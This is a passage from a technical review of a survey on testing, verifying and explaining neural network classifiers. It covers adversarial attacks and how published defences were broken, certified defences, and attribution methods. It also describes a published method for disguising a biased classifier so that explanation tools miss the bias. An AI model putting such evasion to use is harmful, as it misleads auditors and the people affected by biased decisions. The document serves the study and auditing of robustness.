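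Huang and colleagues anticipated this problem in their closing chapter. They note that an input to an ordinary program follows one path, while an input to a network activates many paths at once and the output depends on all of them. They write that neuron-based coverage "does not examine the actual functionality of DNNs" (deep neural networks) and ask for careful validation. They are less cautious in their testing chapter, where they repeat a suggestion that car makers could match coverage measures to safety levels, as the industry does with statement coverage and MC/DC. The studies above support the closing chapter's caution.

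### Replies and newer measures

One reply is that these studies mostly treat adversarial examples as the faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage and fault-finding are separate qualities. A suite of only edge cases may find many failures and cover little, while a suite that covers ordinary conditions thoroughly may find none. The distinction is fair, but it weakens the case for coverage in certification, because a certifier can't take high coverage as a sign that few faults remain if coverage doesn't track faults.

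Other researchers responded with new measures. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) identifies the parts of the network that matter most to its decisions and uses them to judge how varied the tests are. *NPC* (2022) tracks the paths through the network that produce each decision, so covering a new path should mean testing a new kind of decision.

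In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which uses no thresholds. For each layer, NLC calculates how much each neuron's output varies across the tests and how each pair of neurons varies together. It averages the absolute values of these measurements, then adds the averages for all layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed earlier measures.

Kim and colleagues showed that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes both original tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first and 100 if 10 and −10 do. In experiments, the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also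 has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to invent surprise coverage, a competing measure, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues compared the measures. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real test images must score higher than 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images. Kim and colleagues argue that the copies may still produce varied behaviour in the network. Researchers therefore lack an agreed way to tell a good coverage measure from a bad one.

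Two other objections would apply even to a measure that met all of these criticisms. *NCCR* (2025) observes that images with the same label activate much the same neurons, so a test suite's coverage depends partly on which labels it contains, and pushing it towards 100% makes little sense. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the more serious problem that internal coverage can only list what the network has learned. A test set with the same gaps as the training data, such as the missing wheelchair users mentioned earlier, could therefore reach full coverage without revealing those gaps.

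### What a tester can still use

Differential testing compares two networks, or a network and its compressed copy, to find inputs on which they disagree. It doesn't depend on coverage or need labelled inputs. It suits the rounding problem from the previous section, because running the altered network on (0.5, 0.45) in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic exposes the difference. However, networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

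Mutation testing measures the quality of the tests. The tester makes a small change to the network, such as deleting a neuron or altering a weight, and checks whether any test gives a different result. If one does, it has "killed" the changed network, called a mutant. For example, one mutant of the two-neuron network raises the constant in score B from 0.5 to 0.6. The tests p and (0.7, 0.25) still get label A, so a suite with full neuron coverage misses the change. A test at (0.5, 0.45) kills the mutant because score A is 0.55 there, so the label changes from A to B. Surviving mutants can show a tester where to add tests, but some can't be killed, such as the network without its second neuron at radius 0.2. Small changes to the weights may also differ from the faults that poor training data cause.

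Coverage of operating conditions measures how well tests represent the situations a system will encounter, rather than activity inside the network. Huang and colleagues describe a version by Cheng and colleagues for self-driving cars, with criteria such as weather, landscape and partly hidden pedestrians. Ten criteria with three values each give 59,049 complete combinations, too many to test. Cheng and colleagues instead require enough examples of every combination of a few criteria at a time. Taking two at a time leaves 405 combinations. Each scene covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least nine scenes. Engineers can also use weights to require more examples of the most important combinations.

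This list stays the same when engineers retrain the network, whereas structural coverage must be measured again each time. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when it combines structural and input-based measures. Kim and colleagues report that one input-based measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It uses an auxiliary network to extract features from images, then counts combinations of those features.

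Engineers have to write the list of operating conditions, and it can omit the same things as the training data. But safety engineers, accident investigators and drivers can read it and suggest missing entries, which they can't do with a list of neurons. An auditor should ask for the list, the number of tests in each combination of conditions and the failures found in each. The number of tests needed to support a reliability claim is a statistical question that belongs with the safety case.

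## Attacking the network and judging a defence

Several published defences looked strong at first only because their designers had tested them with weak attacks, so judging a defence starts with understanding how attacks search for adversarial examples.

### How attacks search

Most attacks follow a gradient. At p = (0.6, 0.35), the margin of the two-neuron example is 2·x1 − x2 − 0.5, so its gradient is (2, −1). A small increase in x1 raises the margin by twice that increase, and a small increase in x2 lowers the margin by the size of that increase.

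The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes every input number by the same amount ε in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, which training is meant to reduce and which grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label y. θ is the weights, ∇x is the gradient with respect to the inputs, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. If the loss is minus the margin, its gradient at p is (−2, 1) and the signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.2 the step reaches (0.4, 0.55), where A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.5, so the label changes to B. With ε = 0.1 it reaches (0.5, 0.45) and the label is still A, as the proofs in the verification section guarantee.

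FGSM can miss an adversarial example when the network's gradient changes within the allowed region. Suppose the attacker starts from (0.7, 0.25), where both neurons are active, and may change each input by up to 0.22. A's margin over B there is x1 + x2 − 0.5, with gradient (1, 1), so FGSM lowers both inputs and reaches (0.48, 0.03). The attack fails because A scores 0.93 at that point and B scores 0.92. But (0.48, 0.47) is also within the radius, and the network labels it B, with scores of 0.49 for A and 0.5 for B.

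Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one. After each step it moves any input number that has left the allowed range back to the edge. It is an approximate way to solve the problem

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Small steps usually follow the bends better, but they don't help from (0.7, 0.25), because the gradient stays at (1, 1) until (0.48, 0.03). Starting from a random point in the region does help. The second neuron is off in about 27% of the region, and steps that start there lead to (0.48, 0.47). One random start therefore fails about 73% of the time, while ten random starts all fail only about 4% of the time. An auditor who reads that PGD failed should ask how many steps and restarts the tester used.

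FGSM and PGD look for the worst input within a fixed radius. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖v‖_p + c · F(x + v).

Here v is the change, F is negative when the label is wrong, and c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label. In the example, F can be the margin. Under the L2 distance, moving from p directly against the gradient lowers F fastest, and the two scores tie at (0.46, 0.42). The distance from p to that point is 0.157, exactly the L2 radius already proved for p. If c is below about 0.45, the formula is smallest when v is zero, so the attack finds nothing. Huang and colleagues report that this attack is stronger than FGSM and finds much smaller changes, especially under L2.

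They also describe DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current input, jumps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats. One jump from p reaches the same tie. JSMA changes the most influential pixels first to keep the L0 distance small.

Some attacks aren't limited to small distances from the original image. In one of the survey's examples, rotating a picture of a car by at most 30 degrees and shifting it by at most 3 pixels made a leading classifier label it a dog. Only three numbers describe that change, so a tester can try a fine grid of values, which is impossible for arbitrary pixel changes. VeriVis, a testing tool, tests every setting of 12 such transformations, and it found many violations in every classifier its designers tried. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the network on most images, so an attacker can prepare it without knowing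 which image the network will receive.

### The defences in the survey

Adversarial training is the oldest defence on the survey's list and the one that has lasted best. Its modern form, from Madry and colleagues in 2017, chooses the weights θ by solving

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_δ ℓ(x + δ; y; f_θ) ],

where ℓ is the loss, E is the average over the training examples, and each entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. The inner part finds the worst change to each example, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. Huang and colleagues give this formula correctly, but the one they print before it as the basic idea of adversarial training has no δ in it and describes ordinary training.

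In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.2, the inner step finds (0.4, 0.55). Lowering the constant in score B from 0.5 to 0.2 would make label A safe throughout that radius, with a smallest margin of 0.05. But inputs that leave the second neuron off and have an A score between 0.2 and 0.5 would also change from B to A, whether or not A is correct. Real training uses PGD for the inner step, and because PGD can miss the worst change, a network trained this way has no guarantee of robustness.

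Defensive distillation trains a new network on the outputs of an earlier one with the same design. MagNet uses detector networks to reject images that look unlike the training data, and moves the remaining images closer to that data. Huang and colleagues list several more defences, including nine from papers at the ICLR 2018 conference. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

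The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet is a much larger set with a thousand labels. In the CIFAR-10 rows, the attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, unless the table gives another limit.

| Defence | What it does | Images | Accuracy under attack |
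|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on examples found by PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% (changes up to 0.015) |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random and scales up the rest | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
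| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more typical one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an input's distances to its neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and border at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from an image generator | Handwritten digits | 55% |

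Thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and the input transformations were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, but the table gives the figures for each defence alone.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues found that every defence in the table except the two kinds of adversarial training relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

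The effect appears in a version of the two-neuron network that first rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.05. Rounding removes small changes to p, so the gradient there is zero. FGSM and PGD therefore never leave p, however large ε is, and the network looks perfectly robust. An attacker can keep the rounding when computing the scores but ignore it when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (2, −1) again, and a step of 0.2 reaches (0.4, 0.55), which rounding leaves unchanged and the network labels B.

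Athalye and colleagues call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation. It works well against thermometer encoding, a kind of rounding that, with ten levels, turns 0.66 into 1111110000. The designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031. The new attack cut this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained their network on examples from a weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

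To attack a defence that uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, because the gradient for one draw may be useless for the next. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0%. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Random resizing had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried, and they had dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". The averaged attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

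PixelDefend and Defense-GAN pass the image through a long chain of calculations, in which gradients tend to vanish or explode. Ignoring the chain when computing the gradient cut PixelDefend's accuracy from the 46% its designers claimed to 9%. Defense-GAN was the only partial success for the attack, which worked 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues also showed that the image generator can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass on unchanged. The imprecision of its search protected the real version.

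Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either kind of adversarial training, although cascade training had claimed little to begin with.

They posted their paper in February 2018, ten months before the survey first appeared. The survey's May 2020 revision describes all nine defences but does not cite the paper. Huang and colleagues warn that most defences against attackers who know the network have been beaten, citing distillation, MagNet and two detectors as examples. However, they write that combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training can improve robustness, and they present activation pruning as a way to gain robustness with a small loss of accuracy. The survey's description alone is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to accept a defence.

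### Judging a defence now

Athalye and colleagues call for testing a defence with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence then changes, testing has to start again.

They also want claims that others can test, such as "90% accuracy for changes up to 0.031 in L-infinity distance, when the attacker has full access to the network". A claim may assume that some things stay secret, but they think it should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and query the network. They see no value in assuming a limit on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that makes an attack ten times slower has not made the network more robust.

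They list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the weights do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

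The rounded two-neuron network shows the last three signs. The second sign appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding, where examples made against a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack on the network itself left it at 80%. Other researchers later treated the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still be hiding its gradient.

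When a tester uses several attacks, the fair score counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools the network on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the last 50, each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but the fair score is 0%.

AutoAttack applies this rule to a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one (FAB) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one (Square Attack) uses random search without gradients. Researchers sometimes shorten the set, which makes their figures hard to compare. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to matter and tests on a quarter of the images. Its figures are about half a point higher than the public ones.

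Those public figures are on RobustBench, a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its entries in July 2026. The most robust CIFAR-10 network kept 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, above the 47% of 2018. The average was 53% over 98 CIFAR-10 networks at that radius and 47% over 30 ImageNet networks at 4/255. The CIFAR-10 entries were all published by 2024, so newer networks may do better.

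Robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points. For a certifier, this loss is part of the safety case because a pedestrian detector processes far more ordinary images than adversarial ones.

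The figure also depends on the radius. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a smaller type of network trained with PGD keeps 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten labels.

AutoAttack's designers fixed its four attacks before they saw the defence, so it is not an adaptive attack. Someone could, even by accident, build a defence that defeats those four attacks and no others. An auditor should treat the 75.28% as an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, and ask whether anyone has tried an attack designed for that network.

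### Training a network to be provable

Certified defences instead give a lower limit on a network's robustness. In 2018 Wong and Kolter calculated a convex region containing all the neuron values that the allowed changes to the input could produce, and trained the network to reduce the worst loss in that region. Huang and colleagues report that, for handwritten digits, the trained network had a provable test error below 5.8% for any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The result was a landmark, but handwritten digits are an easy test because most of their pixels are pure black or white, so a change of 0.1 hides very little.

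Interval training, which Gowal and colleagues developed, uses the simplest kind of bound, a separate range for each neuron. Its loss is

κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores),

where κ sets the balance between the two. The worst case takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label.

At radius 0.1 around p, this is the inconclusive box from earlier, with a lower bound of 0.55 for A and an upper bound of 0.7 for B, so training treats a robust input as an error. One way to remove the error is to lower the constant in score B from 0.5 to 0.3, which reduces B's upper bound to 0.5, below A's lower bound. The network is then more robust and much easier to verify, because the crudest bound is enough. However, the training also penalises networks that are robust in ways the crude bound can't detect.

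Huang and colleagues note that training a network towards an objective doesn't guarantee that it meets that objective on every input, so certification still requires computing the bound for each input after training.

Provable accuracy is much lower for photographs than for digits. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes CROWN-IBP, which combines interval training with linear relaxation, as the best method of its time for L-infinity changes. At a radius of 8/255, the larger CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP gave a correct and certified label for about 29% of test images on average. One network in Konstantin Kaulen's 2026 verification run, described earlier, reached a proven 35% at the same radius. The top figure on RobustBench is 75%, but that is the share of images on which the attacks tried had failed, not a proven figure.

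### Randomised smoothing

The survey's section on certified defence does not describe randomised smoothing, and the 2020 revision does not cite the 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter that established it. This is a serious gap, because Ghiasi and colleagues credit that paper with the first certifiable defence for ImageNet.

The method makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. If the labels vary too much, the method gives no answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change with an L2 distance below

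R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because moving the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the cloud still mostly overlaps the original. Moving the input a distance d lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. In the example, a move of 0.64 could at worst bring both probabilities to 0.5, where the label could change.

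For the two-neuron network at p with σ = 0.1, about 94% of noisy copies get label A, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.156. This is close to the exact L2 radius of 0.157 because the boundary between the labels is nearly straight around p. The gap can be larger when the boundary is curved.

Nobody needs to see inside the network to apply smoothing, so neither a large network nor secret weights are an obstacle. It has limits of its own:

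- The guarantee covers the smoothed system and not the original network, so the deployed product has to run the network many times for each input.
- The probabilities are estimates. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, one can say with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that caps the radius at about 1.23, however robust the network is.
- More noise allows larger radii but also hides the image. In the CIFAR-10 results of Ghiasi and colleagues, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 raised the average radius only from 0.30 to 0.78.
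- The radius is an L2 distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an L2 radius of 0.64 covers a change to all of them at once only if each changes by at most about 3/255.

### A verifier as a defence

Huang and colleagues write that "every verification method can serve as a defence method". They suggest that a verifier check each input as it arrives and warn the user if it is an adversarial example.

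A verifier can certify a wrong answer because it receives only the altered input. Suppose an attacker has moved p to (0.4, 0.55). B leads there by 0.25, and the lead shrinks by at most 3 per unit of radius, so every input within about 0.083 also gets label B. A verifier that checks a radius of 0.05 would correctly prove that the label is stable, even though B is the wrong label.

The claim holds provided the verifier checks a radius at least as large as the attacker's change. The original input then lies inside the region being checked, and because it has a different label, the altered input fails the check. In the example this requires a radius of 0.2, but p is safe only up to 0.117, so the same check would also reject the genuine input. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether the input was attacked or is genuine but close to a boundary.

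Time is another obstacle, because a car's camera produces many images every second. One-pass bounds can keep up better than complete verifiers, but they return "unknown" more often, and each "unknown" means rejecting an input that may be genuine.

Ghiasi and colleagues built the Shadow Attack to exploit this weakness. It makes a change far larger than the certified radius but keeps it smooth and similar across the colour channels, so it resembles a change in lighting. The attack seeks a wrong label and also pushes the image away from the decision boundary so that the wrong label is certified. In one case, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook with a large certified radius.

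The attack worked best on CIFAR-10. For smoothing with σ = 0.5, the mislabelled attack images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. For the larger CROWN-IBP networks at 8/255, about 33% of attack images were certified with the wrong label, while 29% of natural images were certified with the correct one. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates remain mathematically valid, because the classifier gives the same label to every image within the certified distance.

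On ImageNet the attack was weaker than their text suggests. They write that the false certificates had larger radii on average than the genuine ones, but their table shows the reverse at two of the three noise levels. At σ = 0.5, for instance, the average radius was 0.38 for attack images and 0.61 for natural ones. Requiring a minimum radius would therefore filter out some attacks, but it would also reject natural images with small radii. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) argues that a certified radius of zero would probably prompt a closer look at the input, so it counts an attack as a confident success only if the wrong label comes with a radius above zero.

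## Explaining the network's decisions

A certified radius guarantees that the label will stay the same but doesn't explain why the network assigned it. Huang and colleagues count explanation, alongside certification, as half of trustworthiness. They point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mandates a "right to explanation", so someone whose loan application a model rejected could ask how it reached that decision.

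They sort explanation methods into three kinds:

- An instance-wise explanation concerns one decision. It replaces the input with something simpler, such as a ranking of its pixels by influence.
- A model explanation concerns the whole network. It usually replaces the network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that makes nearly the same predictions.
- An information-flow explanation concerns training. It describes what each layer keeps and discards about the input as the network learns.

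Instance-wise methods account for 19 of the 29 entries in their comparison, and researchers have tested these methods the most.

### Ranking the inputs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the weights. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple weighted sum g to the results by minimising

Σ (f(x′) − g(x′))² · π(x′) + Ω(g).

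Here f is the network, x′ is an altered copy, π is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The weights in g are the explanation.

LIME can explain the margin in the two-neuron example. If the copies are spread evenly over the square of radius 0.1 around p = (0.6, 0.35), and π and Ω are ignored, the best fit has weights of 1.75 for x1 and −0.625 for x2. The network's true weights at p are 2 and −1. The fit differs because the second neuron is active in a quarter of the square, where both weights are 1. LIME's weights therefore depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses.

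The plain gradient avoids that choice but can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the function is flat and the gradient is zero. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

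IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so x gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. This illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

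SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule for sharing out rewards from the theory of cooperative games. It switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input causes. With M inputs, the attribution to input i is

φ_i = Σ_S |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other inputs and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The survey prints a version in which S already contains i. That version can't be computed, because for the full set of inputs it requires the factorial of −1.

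Both methods come with a claim to be the only one that satisfies certain reasonable conditions, yet they disagree about p. With baseline (0, 0), the margin rises from −0.5 to 0.35, and they divide the rise of 0.85 as follows:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.2 | −0.35 |
| SHAP | 0.725 | 0.125 |

Under integrated gradients, x2 counts against label A, but under SHAP it counts for A. On the straight line from the baseline to p, the second neuron is always off, so x2 only lowers score A. SHAP also evaluates the network at (0.6, 0), where the second neuron is on and the margin is 0.1. Raising x2 from there to 0.35 switches that neuron off and increases the margin to 0.35.

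Huang and colleagues write that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy conditions including sensitivity (an input that alone changes the output must get some credit) and implementation invariance (networks that compute the same function must get the same explanation). Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed the method, say that others also satisfy these two conditions. They claim uniqueness only among methods that follow a single path from the baseline and treat interchangeable inputs alike. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as SHAP does, gives different answers, and that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others had found counterexamples even to these narrower claims, and prove uniqueness under four different sets of conditions.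 The claim that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms therefore doesn't give an auditor a reason to believe its numbers.

Concept activation vectors explain a network's decisions using concepts that people recognise, such as stripes, instead of pixels. The user supplies images of the concept, and the method finds the direction in one layer's neuron values that separates them from other images. It then tests, for every image of a class such as zebras, whether a small step in that direction raises the network's zebra score. If it does for 90 of 100 zebra images, stripes get a concept score of 0.9. The concept score ignores the size of each rise, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly for every image gets a 1.

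### Explaining the model and its training

Influence functions trace a network's behaviour back to its training examples. The question is how the trained weights θ would have changed if one example z had counted slightly more in training. The answer is

I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, and H, a table of second derivatives, measures how sharply the average loss curves around θ. Removing z from n examples changes the weights by roughly −I(z)/n, so nobody has to retrain the network.

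A simple example is a model that just outputs the average of ten numbers. Suppose the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. With squared error as the loss, I(z) is 14 − 5 = 9, so the formula predicts that dropping the 14 lowers the average by 9/10 = 0.9. The average actually falls by 1, from 5 to 4, so the formula is only approximate even for a loss this simple.

The account of training comes from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who in 2017 applied an older idea called the information bottleneck. For each layer, they estimated how much the neuron values reveal about the input and about the correct label. They reported a fitting phase, in which both amounts rise, and a longer compression phase, in which the layer loses information about the input but keeps gaining information about the label. They attributed the network's ability to handle new inputs to compression.

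Huang and colleagues record the objection of several later papers that a trained network contains no randomness, so the information a layer holds about the input is either constant or infinite and can't fall. Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the original plots showed a different quantity, calculated after sorting each neuron's values into a user-chosen number of bins. The critics proposed adding noise to the network to make the information measure meaningful, and the survey leaves the debate open. The outcome matters little to a certifier, who has to judge one finished network rather than training in general.

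### The same label with a different explanation

The input (0.7, 0.25) is 0.1 away from p, and the proofs in the verification section guarantee that it also gets label A. Integrated gradients gives x1 an attribution of 0.7 there and x2 an attribution of 0.25, so x2 counts for A, although it counted against A at p. The sign changes once the second neuron switches on, which can happen after a move of about 0.033. The certified radius of the label is 0.117, more than three times the radius within which the attributions keep their signs.

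Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found the same weakness in image classifiers. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network labelled correctly and searched for changes of at most 8 brightness steps per pixel that would alter the explanation but not the label. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's value with a reference value. On average, random noise alone displaced more than 70% of the pixels ranked as the 1,000 most important, and deliberate attacks were far more effective. In a photograph of a truck, one attack moved the emphasis to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

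Influence functions also failed under attack. For a network that tells roses from sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five after an attack of the same size.

According to Ghorbani and colleagues, each map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own input, and the maps differ because the network's behaviour changes between the two inputs. This is true of the two-neuron example, where raising x2 lowers the margin at p and raises it at (0.7, 0.25). But a doctor who uses such a map to choose where to take a biopsy needs it to hold for nearly identical scans, and a certificate for the label does not guarantee that. An auditor who receives an explanation as evidence should ask for the radius within which it stays the same.

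### What the survey counts as valid

Huang and colleagues call an explanation valid when

eval_H(x, expl(f, x)) > 1 − ε.

The function eval_H returns a number between 0 and 1 for how highly people rate an explanation of the input x, and ε is a small number. An explanation is valid if people rate it close to 1. This human rating is described as the ground truth, though it is hard to approximate.

People see only the input and the explanation, so the network f plays no part in their rating. A program that ignored the network and always returned the explanation people like best would count as valid for every network at every input. The definition therefore measures how convincing an explanation is. This matters because an accident investigator has to understand the explanation, but it is not evidence that the network works as described.

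An edge detector traces the outlines in a picture without using any network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, which are images that highlight the pixels a method scores as important. A person asked to rank explanations of a network's decision about a bird photograph could easily prefer the outline of the bird, even if an edge detector drew it.

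### Testing explanations against the network

Adebayo and colleagues also devised a test that does involve the network. They replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM.

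A second experiment shuffled the training labels, so the network could only memorise them. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than guessing on new images. The plain gradient and GradCAM changed again, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

In the integrated gradients maps, the bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised, but the positive and negative values stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers changed. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input appears in the map whatever the weights are. Someone judging by eye, as the survey's definition requires, could have accepted a map of a network that had learned nothing. The survey's chapter describes guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM but does not mention this test, published two months before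 the survey.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test depends on the images and the task. It uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map has to pick out that object. Guided backpropagation passes this version, so its failure in the original test may come partly from pictures whose single object stands out to any network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test, on a new type of image classifier, and reports that the maps change greatly when the weights are randomised. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still be misleading.

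Explanations can also mislead because someone wants them to. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both tools run the model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real record. They trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a classifier

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is a biased rule and ψ a harmless one. In one experiment, on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, f predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and for nobody else. The harmless rule used a made-up feature unrelated to race.

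LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise removed race from first place for 84% of the defendants, and for only 67% when ψ used two made-up features. The version built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule on only 91% of defendants, and on 75% of cases in a dataset on crime in US communities. Slack and colleagues write in their introduction that the tools did not flag the sensitive feature for any test record, but their SHAP results do not support so strong a claim.

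An auditor with real records could have exposed this classifier without any explanation method by comparing its predictions by race, because the disguise works only if the classifier stays biased on real people. Researchers are still looking for ways to protect explanation methods, and *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the same experiment to find one.

Attribution methods have limits even when used honestly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered whether raising an input would raise the output, as a rejected loan applicant might ask about a credit score, and whether the output depends on an input at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each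 input's attribution depends only on its own function.

The proof constructs, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, a model that has both. One model can rise with an input and another can fall, and both get the same attribution. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't guarantee better than

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

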